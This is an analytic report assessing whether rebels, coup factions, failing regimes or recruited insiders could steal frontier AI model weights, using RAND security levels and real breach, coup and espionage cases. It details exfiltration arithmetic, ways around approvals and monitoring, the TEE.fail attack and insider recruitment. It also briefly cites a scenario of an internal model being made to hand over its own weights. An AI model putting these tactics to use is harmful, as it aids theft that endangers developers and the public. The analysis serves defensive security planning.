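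On 26 February 2022 the gang broke into Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI models. It claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data, including source code and employees' passwords, according to Krebs on Security (2022). ITPro's *Nvidia hackers leak 190GB of data allegedly stolen from Samsung* reports that the gang then leaked about 190 gigabytes of data from Samsung, which confirmed that the breach involved some of the source code for its Galaxy devices. In March, Microsoft confirmed a theft of source code. RAND cites the Microsoft breach as an example of what can happen even to organisations that have invested heavily in security.

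The board studied Lapsus$ and several similar gangs together because investigators could not always tell them apart. The gangs bought stolen passwords, tricked employees and hijacked phone numbers to receive login codes sent by text message. Lapsus$ advertised for insiders and offered those at phone companies up to $20,000 a week. Once inside a network, the gangs searched for passwords and keys that employees had left in spreadsheets, chat channels and shared folders. Researchers saw no zero-days (attacks on software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about) in the attacks the board studied.

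Lapsus$ tried to take over phone accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it. The board found that companies with several layers of defence held up best, especially if they used login apps or physical tokens instead of text messages and spotted odd account activity quickly. Police eventually caught several of the gang's members.

#### Would the same approach work on weights?

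The Lapsus$ hack of Nvidia weakens the idea that a model's size protects it from theft. If the gang's claim is true, it copied about 1 terabyte of data, half the size of a 2-terabyte model, from one of the richest technology companies in the world.

But part of a model is close to useless to a thief, unlike part of a company's source code. The 190 gigabytes stolen from Samsung were enough to embarrass the company, but the same amount of a 2-terabyte model would be less than a tenth of its weights, and the model would not run. Compression like that in Brown and colleagues' tests could shrink the whole model to about 144 gigabytes, if the company stores each weight in two bytes. But the thief would have to compress it on the victim's computers, which takes more access than copying files from a shared folder.

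The bigger difference is access, since many engineers need to read source code to do their jobs but very few need to copy weights. Suppose a company has 2,000 engineers, of whom 1,000 can read the source code and 20 can access the weights. A gang that hijacks ten of their accounts at random is almost certain to get at least one that can read the source code (1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999), but has only about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one that can access the weights (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Real thieves would look for those 20 people, which would raise their chances, but the company can also protect 20 accounts much better than 2,000.

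Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to roughly the low tens, which is close to the figure of 20. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical, so some AI companies may not have done it. Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops in 2025, and Lapsus$ could have stolen weights kept that way. The board found that gangs like Lapsus$ often got in through a company's suppliers, and the group that reached Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 similarly went through a contractor.

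The gang's history also suggests that distance is less of an obstacle than the rebels' record implies. After the gang attacked Brazil's health ministry in December 2021, its next 15 victims were all in Latin America or Portugal, according to Krebs on Security. By February 2022 it had moved on to American technology companies. A rebel movement with young supporters in London or California could in principle learn to do the same as quickly. None is known to have done so, perhaps because people with those skills find it easier to make money from crime than to steal for a cause.

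Speed may be the biggest worry for anyone trying to keep weights from a losing side. Lapsus$ went from its first known attacks to breaching Nvidia in months, well short of the year that an OC4 operation takes. Its break-ins were short-lived, but they would be enough for a thief who didn't mind being noticed afterwards.

### Which of them reach OC3?

RAND's examples of OC3 include "well-resourced terrorist organizations", but the groups in this section vary widely in how closely they fit the OC3 definition. Outsiders don't know their staffing or budgets, so the grades here are estimates based on what the groups have done.

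| Group | Ten experienced professionals | Months of work | Existing infrastructure | Estimated grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas, before October 2023 | Probably | Yes | Yes, by its own account since 2014 | OC3 |
| Lebanese Cedar | Probably | Yes, possibly years | Yes, including its own malware | OC3 |
| Cyber Partisans | Plausible, but numbers unclear | Yes, a year inside Aeroflot by their own account | Probably | OC3 |
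| OilAlpha | Unknown | Yes, since 2022 | Some | OC2 to OC3 |
| Islamic State supporters | No sign of them | No | No sign of it | OC1 to OC2 |
| Lapsus$ | Eight to ten people, some of them minors | A few, spread over many victims | Mostly rented servers and other people's tools | OC2 on paper, OC3 by results |

Hamas has the best claim to OC3 among the armed movements, because its hacking unit lasted. In October 2022 it acknowledged that it had set up the unit as early as 2014, according to OODA Loop's *Maturing HAMAS Information Operations Gives Iran Another Asset in the Region*. Few OC3 groups have every OC3 skill, and Hamas may deserve the top score for tricking people in Israel but not for finding zero-days, since it isn't known to have used one in the campaigns described here.

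Islamic State was the richest of these groups and fits the grade worst. In 2015 it governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria and earned large sums from oil and taxes. It could easily have spent $1 million on a hacking operation, but it relied on a volunteer who had broken into one company's web server.

A rebel group that reached OC3 would probably still be unable to steal weights from a company at SL3. Hamas has hacked soldiers' phones, Lebanese Cedar unpatched servers and the Cyber Partisans a state airline, but none of them is known to have got past defences at that level. They would have a realistic chance against an AI company at SL2, particularly one that leaves spare copies of its weights on researchers' machines. A gang as young as Lapsus$ might also succeed against such a company.

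## Could a coup faction seize weights held in its own country?

Unlike rebels and teenage hackers, coup plotters may already control part of a state. An officer in an intelligence agency can give orders to trained hackers, and a general can send soldiers into a building. But plotters have to hide from the rest of the state until they strike, and then they usually win or lose within days.

### A year of plotting, then one night

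The Turkish plotters of July 2016 planned to strike in the early hours of the morning, but they moved at about ten the evening before because an army major had warned the intelligence service that afternoon. By morning they were losing. The Wagner mutiny in Russia was just as short. On the evening of 23 June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin turned his mercenary company, Wagner, against the country's military leaders. His fighters took over an army headquarters in the southern city of Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow, but he called them off about a day later.

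Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, political scientists who compiled a widely used list of coups, call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. About half of the 457 attempts they counted from 1950 to 2010 met that test. An OC4 operation takes about a year, so plotters would have to carry out a remote theft before the coup.

Every extra person who knows of a plot might give it away. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any month. Twenty plotters would then have a 79 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year (0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.79). If they also confided in the hundred people an OC4 operation needs, the chance would fall to 24 per cent (0.999¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24).

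Plotters who ran an intelligence service could avoid this by plausibly telling the hackers that the theft was an official job. But their loyal colleagues might then get the model too, and the plotters would lose their advantage over the government. A botched theft could also draw American investigators to people who need to go unnoticed. And a stolen model seems unlikely to help a coup more than a freely available one would, since the outcome usually depends on which army units obey.

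### Soldiers in the server room

A coup faction would more naturally use soldiers than hackers. RAND distinguishes an armed break-in, in which a trained team may drug or overpower the guards, from a military takeover of the whole site. Its example of a break-in was carried out without state backing, by robbers who incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and stole server equipment. It was the fourth such raid there in two years.

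The threat of retaliation discourages a foreign army from attempting a takeover, but it matters less to soldiers acting in their own country. RAND's scores mostly assume a foreign state trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil.

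Myanmar's 2021 coup showed how quickly soldiers can get into data centres. Reuters' *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector to spy* reports that the army sent armed men into data centres across the country at midnight on 1 February, the day of the coup, to cut internet cables. At one site where employees resisted, the soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors. The Japan Times (2021) reports that soldiers also snipped wires without knowing what they were cutting. Shutting off the internet took little technical knowledge, but copying a particular file requires someone who knows which machine holds it and how to unlock it.

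South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had an aim closer to theft when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. He sent troops to the National Election Commission to look for evidence of election fraud, and they photographed its servers. An officer in military counterintelligence later testified that his commander had told him to copy the servers or take them away. The officer's unit did neither, and Yoon backed down after about six hours without getting the data.

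### Where the copies are

To run a model in a data centre, a company needs a copy of the weights there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to the leading closed models through cloud regions (clusters of data centres) in many countries. Outsiders can't easily tell which regions hold weights, because the cloud companies often forward requests to machines in another country.

The countries with the most recent coups are unlikely to hold frontier model weights. Armies have seized power since 2020 in Myanmar, Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Sudan, and none of the three companies has a cloud region in any of them. Thailand is a more plausible case because its army has taken power about a dozen times since 1932, most recently in 2014, and Amazon opened a region there in January 2025. It is not publicly known whether that region holds a frontier model's weights.

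#### The Gulf

The largest concentration of frontier weights outside the United States and China may soon be in the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi the largest of its kind outside the United States. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls it the first foreign site in the company's programme to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world".

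The site's first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026, and in October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that phase as almost finished. Everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. If those models run at the site, their weights will be held there.

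A coup in the UAE would probably come from inside a ruling family. The country has had no national coup since its founding in 1971, but members of Sharjah's ruling family tried to seize that emirate in 1972 and 1987. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, the company leading the campus, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). So a relative who took over the state might gain control of the buildings without sending soldiers. There is no public sign that anyone is planning this.

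In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Such attacks could destroy weights but wouldn't let Iran steal them. Reuters reports that officials now want to spread Stargate UAE's later phases across the country, put some facilities underground and add air defences. These measures wouldn't stop the host country's own soldiers from seizing weights, and each extra site that held weights would also need protecting.

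Other Gulf projects are less likely to attract weight thieves. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* finds that most new deals in the region apply existing technology instead of pursuing the most advanced models.

#### Government and customer premises

Some governments have frontier models on their own computers. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's best models, on a classified network. Isolation like this makes remote theft much harder, but it doesn't protect the weights from the people who guard the building.

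Google lets customers run Gemini in their own data centres, including on networks with no outside connection. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called it the first closed frontier model available this way, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic did not generally offer their latest models on customers' premises. Note's *Run Gemini anywhere, including on-premises, with Google Distributed Cloud*, a summary of Google's announcement, names customers including three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese phone company KDDI. Coups are very unlikely in Singapore and Japan. Another customer, Liquid C2, belongs to a technology group that works across Africa, where several countries have had recent coups, though Liquid C2 may well keep its machines in a more stable country.

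### What the soldiers would find

Companies can store weights encrypted on disk and keep the key elsewhere. RAND asks for this at SL2, with a separate system to manage the keys. Soldiers who took only the disks would then be unable to read the weights. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a running machine holds a readable copy unless it uses confidential computing.

Threatening the staff might not help much either. At SL3, RAND recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights and that each copy require approval from several people, including a senior executive. Those people are unlikely to be on site. Thiergart said that frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert to live beside a data centre, which she considered a problem for security. In a coup their absence would be an advantage, because the soldiers would find guards and technicians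 who have no authority to unlock anything.

Keeping the keys abroad would also make the plotters' usual methods work against them. If a server has to fetch its key from the developer every time it starts, soldiers who cut the cables, as Myanmar's did, or shut off the power would lock themselves out. A developer that heard about the coup first could refuse to send the key, or delete it and make that encrypted copy useless. But if the soldiers cut the connection and left the power on, the developer couldn't reach a machine that was still running.

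#### Confidential computing after a seizure

Confidential computing is meant to protect that running machine. In RAND's version, which it recommends at SL4, the chip creates the key inside a protected area, and the key never leaves. The area runs only code that the company has audited and signed. This code can release the model's answers but not its weights, so someone holding the machine could ask the model questions but couldn't copy it.

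The known weakness is physical attack. In October 2025 academics at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server processors that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. An attacker with physical access can recover the secret keys a machine uses to prove it is genuine, then pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. This could also undermine Nvidia's protections, which depend partly on the server's main processor. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design their processors' security features to withstand physical attacks.

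TEE.fail works best while the developer still trusts the machine and keeps sending it keys, so it suits an attacker who can control the building unnoticed for a while. A developer would probably stop sending keys once it saw that a coup was under way. Breaking into the chip itself is harder. RAND thinks that probably only large organisations that do this work regularly have the expertise, so a few officers with a seized server would need months and a specialist laboratory.

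Google already uses confidential computing for some of the weights it sends abroad. Google Cloud says it runs Gemini on customers' premises using Nvidia's Blackwell chips with confidential computing, which Nvidia says lets model owners prevent unauthorised access. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, an unsigned web article, claims that even someone who physically holds the machine can't get at the model, and its headline says the model vanishes when the power goes off. All of these claims come from the sellers or repeat what they say, and TEE.fail is a reason to doubt that the protection would hold against a skilled attacker with time.

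It is less clear how the developers protect weights in ordinary cloud regions or will protect them in the Gulf. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in May 2024 that companies could not yet encrypt weights while using them. He suggested keeping the chips and weights in a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with tighter access. That would stop a curious technician, but soldiers could force their way in. The changes Reuters describes at the Abu Dhabi campus are defences against drones and missiles. None of the leading developers appears to have said publicly that it uses confidential computing on every server that holds its frontier weights.

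| What the faction seizes | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Disks, with the keys stored abroad | Nothing it can read |
| A running server without confidential computing | A readable copy, if it has specialists who can extract the weights before the machine shuts down |
| A running server with confidential computing | Possibly the use of the model, but not the weights without a difficult physical attack |
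| An isolated machine on a customer's premises, with working logins | The use of the model, which the developer can't cut off remotely |

The last case may be the most useful to a coup faction, which wouldn't need to steal the weights if it could walk into a ministry and log in. Google couldn't monitor or ban a user on an isolated machine. But the model would keep whatever safeguards its developer had trained into it, and the faction couldn't sell it. Without updates, the model would also fall behind free ones within a year or so.

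### A government has more time

A government that hosts weights has the access a coup faction would have, but it has that access for years and doesn't need force to get it. It can send inspectors into the building, demand help from the local operator and let a laboratory work on one machine while the others run normally. TEE.fail is therefore much more dangerous when a host government uses it than when a faction uses it during a coup. A coup faction that wins gains the same advantages, because it becomes the government.

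Syria, Myanmar, Iran and Venezuela are poor candidates for such a seizure, however. American sanctions and export controls have kept large AI data centres out of them, and no AI company would choose to store its best model there. A company can also delete its copies if a host country declines slowly, as Syria did. The danger is more serious when a country that its partners trusted collapses suddenly.

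Revolutionaries have taken over other American technology held in their own country. In the 1970s the United States sold Iran the F-14, its most advanced fighter aircraft. On New Year's Eve 1977 President Carter called the Shah's Iran an island of stability. The Shah fled in January 1979, and the revolutionaries inherited 79 of the aircraft. They kept some flying for decades, even though the United States cut off spare parts.

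Weights are easier to destroy than fighter aircraft, provided the developer acts before it loses contact. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusted host country has a 1 per cent chance each year of a sudden hostile takeover. If the new rulers had an even chance of reaching a running machine before the developer deleted the weights, and then a one-in-five chance of extracting a readable copy, the yearly risk of theft would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one in a thousand. With ten such hosts, it would be about 1 per cent a year. Better confidential computing would lower the chance of extraction, and each new host country would add to the total risk.

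## Could a recruited employee do it for them?

A developer can delete its weights from a data centre before soldiers reach the machines, but it can't shut out its own researchers, who need the model to do their jobs. The possibility of recruiting one of them is therefore the strongest objection to the view that only great powers can steal frontier weights. A hundred hackers might spend a year trying to reach a server that some employees use every day, and a regime that recruited one of those employees might not need the hackers.

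RAND counts even an insider with little money and no hacking skill as an OC3 attacker, and it does not expect SL2 to stop one. Its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that companies should work hard to stop them. At SL2, everyone on the team that develops a model can have access to its weights, and a researcher may copy them to another company server as long as the copy has the same protection, so the company has to trust the whole team.

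### What SL3 adds

At SL3, RAND's main measures against insiders are:

- **Few people with access.** At most 100 people can run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits what comes out. At most 50 can work on them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 can copy them. Permissions expire unless someone renews them.
- **Software that doesn't allow copying.** Most researchers work through programs that return answers or training results but never the weights themselves.
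- **Approval by several people.** At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so one employee can't quietly open a way to the weights.
- **Monitoring.** Staff and automatic systems look for unusual traffic, such as very long connections or large outputs that no human could read. Employees know about the monitoring, which may deter them.
- **Screening.** The company checks every employee's background and screens people with access again every six months. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases that ended in a conviction, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

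The limit on output is the hardest of these to get around, because it applies even to a researcher with full permission to run code. RAND suggests keeping a year's output below 1 per cent of the size of the weights, which is 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. Its example quotas are much looser. If 50 researchers can each take out a gigabyte a month, together they can take 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 per cent of the model.

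One dishonest researcher with that quota would still need 167 years to copy the full file. If he could first compress it to 144 gigabytes, which Brown and colleagues' tests suggest is possible, he would need 12 years, and five researchers working together would need nearly two and a half years. RAND advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their real size.

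Approval rules are easier to get around, because a thief can do without a willing approver if a busy one will sign whatever a trusted colleague sends. Finding two approvers who would knowingly help is harder. If one employee in a hundred would, the chance that two picked at random both would is one in 10,000.

SL3's software rules also conflict with how researchers work. RAND noted in 2024 that many of the tools researchers use, including popular software for studying how models work inside, need full access to the weights and so fall short of SL3. A company that makes exceptions for these tools gives some researchers the access that SL3 is supposed to remove.

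### Employees who took documents

One of the most consequential insider thefts on record helped Pakistan after it lost a war to India in December 1971 and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. A few months after the war, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with an engineering firm that worked on uranium centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. That autumn he spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating secret centrifuge designs from German into Dutch.

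Khan took documents home, and a colleague became suspicious and warned the firm. In December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. He later sold centrifuge technology to other countries, including Libya.

Pakistan got the designs with little effort because Khan volunteered, but it needed roughly a decade to produce weapons-grade uranium with them. It could wait because, although it had lost a war, it was not about to collapse. Stolen weights would work as soon as someone loaded them onto enough chips, so an insider at an AI company could be more useful to a regime with a year left than Khan would have been.

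Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, took secrets for his own start-up. He stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said he spent about a year pasting text from internal files into a notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models, according to Business Today (2026).

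In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The judge later set aside the espionage counts, finding that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Business Today. Ding was sentenced to a year less one day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). That sentence may not deter someone with a large enough offer.

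A February 2026 case comes closer to involving a regime under strain. American prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing trade secrets, some of which they allegedly took to Iran. All three are Iranian nationals, and the secrets concerned Google's Tensor phone processor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to an outside messaging platform, and that copies later reached her husband's and sister's work computers at two other companies.

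Google's security systems detected her activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed a statement denying that she had shared anything, while she and her husband allegedly began photographing computer screens. The night before they flew to Iran that December, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen, and the photographs were allegedly opened on one of her devices in Iran. These are allegations, and prosecutors have not named a recipient in Iran or said that its government asked for the secrets.

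### Employees who looked up customers

Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees to find out about critics of the royal family, according to American prosecutors. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed partnerships with Middle Eastern media, looked up private details of accounts. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, viewed the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015. Twitter confronted Alzabarah that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A court sentenced Abouammo to three and a half years in prison in 2022 and ordered him to give up $242,000, the value of a watch and payments he had received.

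In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed much more junior workers, its overseas customer-support contractors, to copy the names, addresses, identity documents and account balances of about 69,000 customers. The criminals wanted to use the data to trick customers into handing over their money, and they demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, fired the contractors and offered the same sum as a reward for information about the criminals. Reuters later reported that an outsourcing firm had caught one of its employees in India photographing her work screen with her phone.

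The support contractors couldn't reach customers' passwords or the keys to their money, and nobody's job at Twitter required access to anything as closely guarded as frontier weights. At an AI company too, bribes would work most easily on poorly paid contractors, who usually have the least access. But in April 2026 a contractor's login was enough to reach Anthropic's Mythos model, so even contractors can have too much access.

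### North Korea's job applicants

North Korea gets its own people hired, so it doesn't have to find a disloyal employee. Thousands of its IT workers apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send most of their pay to the government. They rely on helpers abroad to receive the company laptops and keep them switched on, so that the workers seem to be in the right country. An Arizona woman helped North Koreans work for more than 300 American companies and earn over $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025.

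In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American firm that trains companies to resist hackers, admitted it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. As soon as his laptop arrived, he started loading malware onto it, and the firm's security staff isolated the machine within half an hour. KnowBe4 said it lost no data.

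Others have got further. American prosecutors said in 2025 that a North Korean worker had accessed export-controlled files at a California defence company that develops AI-powered equipment. The FBI warned the same year that some North Korean workers were copying their employers' source code and demanding a ransom for it.

This is the cheapest way to place someone inside a foreign company, and North Korea has done it at scale. Getting such a worker onto the team that handles frontier weights would be much harder. An AI company can require candidates to meet in person and work in its offices, and new employees don't normally get sensitive access for some time. Most of the North Korean workers are also there to earn wages, which they tend to lose if they steal anything.

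Failing regimes and rebel movements couldn't quickly copy the method. It takes years of training programmers and a state that can keep control of them abroad, partly because their families are at home.

### Getting terabytes past the monitoring

None of these people is known to have taken anything near the size of a frontier model. Five thousand pages at 100 kilobytes each come to half a gigabyte, a four-thousandth of a 2-terabyte file. A portable drive that holds 2 terabytes fits in a pocket, so copying the weights onto the drive would be harder than carrying them out. Ding could read the pages he copied because he worked for the company that wrote them, and Coinbase's contractors could open customer records because they had to answer customers. But at SL3, almost nobody's job involves reading the weights.

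Photographing a screen evades software that watches for file transfers, but it is far too slow for stealing weights. If each photograph captured 5,000 characters, each representing half a byte, copying a 2-terabyte model would take 800 million photographs, or about 127 years at one every five seconds. Even if a thief could fit a thousand times more data on the screen, he would need 800,000 photographs.

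But companies often catch insiders late. Google cut off Ghandali after hundreds of files had allegedly left the company, and Alzabarah had looked at thousands of accounts before Twitter confronted him. Detection that late would not protect model weights. These are also cases that companies or police discovered, so they probably make insiders look clumsier than they are.

A recruit could also help without copying the weights. He could describe how the company stores them, say who can approve a copy, or let outside hackers use his login. RAND notes that human spying is often one step in a larger attack. A regime that recruited an employee and hired ten good hackers would have the strengths of both an insider and a criminal syndicate. It might then have someone who could get through each of SL3's two layers of security.

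AI tools inside the company could make a recruit more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's files might show employees information they aren't permitted to see. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* suggests that a malicious employee could take over an internal model and have it hand its own weights to a foreign government. No one is known to have done this. Limiting what internal models can reach, as a company does with its staff, would reduce both risks.

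### What can a losing side offer?

Employees with access to frontier weights are expensive to bribe. If an engineer expects to earn $800,000 a year for the next ten years and thinks there is a 50% chance that a theft would cost her all of it, she would need $4 million just to break even, before counting the risk of prison. That is four times the budget of an OC3 operation, though a failing regime could probably raise it.

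Real bribes are often much smaller, because the people who take them don't make this calculation. They may be in debt, angry at their employer or sure that nobody will notice. In 2023 American authorities arrested two Navy sailors for passing military information to China, and one of them had taken less than $15,000.

A failing regime also has trouble making believable promises. Alzabarah could escape to Saudi Arabia because he knew its government would still be there, and Pakistan made Khan a national hero. Someone who stole for Assad in the autumn of 2024 could have fled to a country whose government fell within weeks. Such a regime would have to pay in advance, and a recruit who has already been paid has less reason to go through with the theft.

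Recruiting someone through ideology costs less than paying them, and their loyalty can last longer. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied for Cuba for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. She memorised secrets at work and typed them up at home, but nobody could memorise a model's weights. Cuba was poor, but its intelligence service was patient and knew how to look after her.

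Rebel movements may have more appeal of this kind than failing regimes do. Few engineers in San Francisco would risk prison for a dictator who is about to fall, but the Tamil Tigers raised money for years from Tamils in Canada and Britain. A movement with similar support abroad might find a volunteer, though giving money to a cause is much less risky than stealing from an employer for it.

A recruiter can also lie about who he works for. RAND points out that he can invent a story to suit the employee's beliefs, for example that the company should be more open or that AI progress should slow down. This hides a failing regime's bad reputation, one of its biggest handicaps. A recruiter for Assad could have posed as a campaigner or a rival company's agent. But the regime would need a good actor who understood the AI industry. An employee who believed that the weights should be public might also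 publish them, which would give the regime no advantage over its enemies.

The last way to recruit an employee is to threaten them. RAND cites a press report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. A regime with a secret police can do the same to an engineer whose parents still live in the country, even if it has no skilled spies abroad. Rebels can threaten only relatives who live in territory they hold. A threat loses its force when the regime loses control, and a frightened employee has a strong reason to ask the FBI for help. Making a threat is also easier than using it to get an employee through a theft that takes weeks of careful work.

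### How many employees could it reach?

Most failing regimes and rebel movements could probably reach only a few people at any one lab, and those few would rarely include someone with access to the weights. In the earlier example, 20 of a company's 2,000 engineers can copy the weights. If a regime can approach ten of the 2,000 through contacts such as a relative or an old classmate, and each engineer has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of the ten has access and agrees is about 1 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). If the company is at SL2 and 300 people have access, the chance is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14).

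Approaching people also risks exposure. If nine of the ten refuse and each has a 30 per cent chance of telling the company, the chance that all nine keep quiet is about 4 per cent (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). A recruiter who approached everyone he could would almost certainly be exposed. A good intelligence service studies people for months first and approaches only those most likely to agree, a skill that money can't buy quickly.

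Iran could probably reach more employees than Syria, Myanmar or Venezuela, because many Iranian engineers work in Silicon Valley. Their nationality is a poor guide to whether they would help, since many of them left because they disliked the government. Montes and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, were Americans with no family in the countries they served. A company that focused its security checks on staff from hostile countries could miss a spy like Hanssen and lose good engineers.

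### How much capacity does a recruit save?

How much a recruited employee would help depends on the actor and on the company's defences. This can only be estimated, because no losing side is known to have recruited anyone at a frontier AI company.

| Actor | Main means of recruitment | How far a recruit could lower the capacity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Money, threats to relatives, refuge | From OC4 to about OC3 at SL2; at SL3 it would still need hackers and luck |
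| North Korea | Its own people under false identities | Much the same, if one of them got sensitive access |
| A collapsing regime such as Syria in 2024 | Threats, and cash in advance | Very little, because it had no time to find anyone |
| A rebel movement with educated supporters abroad | Ideology, some money | Potentially to OC2 or below at SL2, but only if the right person volunteers |
| A coup faction | A share of power if the coup succeeds | Very little, unless its members already run spies abroad |

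At a lab with SL2 security, one well-placed employee could plausibly steal the weights alone, and the group would need little more than a way to contact the employee and somewhere to store the files. This is the only way a rebel movement without skilled hackers could steal frontier weights. It would depend mostly on luck, because the movement can't choose when someone like Khan will write to it.

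At SL3, the company has split the necessary access among several people, so one recruit would probably speed up the theft but not complete it. The regime would still need hackers who could use what he gave them, and an intelligence service that could keep him working without either of them making a mistake. Iran might manage that. A government that has lost its engineers and is using its remaining spies to watch its own citizens probably could not, even if it found a willing employee.

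## Would hired hackers or a foreign intelligence service steal the weights for them?

A regime that recruits an employee at a well-defended AI company still needs hackers to finish the theft, and the most desperate regimes have usually lost theirs. Such a regime could pay someone else's hackers or turn to a friendly state, whose intelligence service may have been trying to get into the same company for years.

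### What a government can buy

Companies have long sold hacking to governments that can't do it themselves. *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues, 2021) splits the business into five parts: finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, writing malware, running the servers that control it, managing operations, and training staff. A government with money but little know-how can buy all five from an "access-as-a-service" firm. The best known is the Israeli company NSO Group. By 2018, researchers had traced its spyware to 45 countries.

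Sudan's intelligence service became such a customer seven years before a coup removed the country's ruler, Omar al-Bashir. In 2012 it paid 960,000 euros for software from Hacking Team, an Italian firm, that could remotely infect a phone or computer and copy its contents, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Documents Confirm Hacking Team Sells Spyware to Repressive Countries* (2015). A company engineer who ran a training session in January 2014 reported that none of the trainees was ready to use the product, nine in ten had trouble typing a username, and many struggled to move the mouse. Hacking Team cut off the service that November, while a United Nations sanctions panel was asking about the sale.

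Ethiopia's security agency could at least use the software, but it helped researchers trace the attack by sending two malicious documents from the same email address. Hacking Team's operations chief called the agency reckless and clumsy, though he noted that its 700,000 euros was "a relevant sum". The company eventually offered Ethiopia a new contract with more training and supervision.

Hacking Team was more wary of countries in open conflict, but not consistently. In April 2011, a month after protests broke out in Syria, its Middle East manager was discussing the product with a Syrian contact, who thought it could be very interesting "after the mess that's happened lately". By 2015 the chief executive doubted he could sell to Libya, because it was a failed state. The company asked a law firm twice a year which countries it could legally supply, so a regime at war with its own people risked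 losing its supplier when it needed one.

#### A warlord's spyware

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary army, may have come closer than any other armed group to buying spyware for a rebellion. According to the Greek news outlet Inside Story, a jet from Cyprus landed in Khartoum on 18 May 2022, where two RSF jeeps were waiting, and left 45 minutes later. Inside Story, which investigated the flight with Haaretz and Lighthouse Reports, reported that the plane carried Predator, phone spyware sold by Intellexa. *Sudan's Warring Parties Fight to Control Information* (2023), an article in US Africa Command's magazine ADF, says the RSF took the spyware to its stronghold in Darfur before the regular army could intercept it. The RSF and the army went to war eleven months after the flight.

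The delivery was meant to be secret, but an Intellexa engineer's social media post revealed the plane, according to the European Press Prize. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, says the investigation covered flights between April and August 2022. It's unclear whether the RSF ever got the system working.

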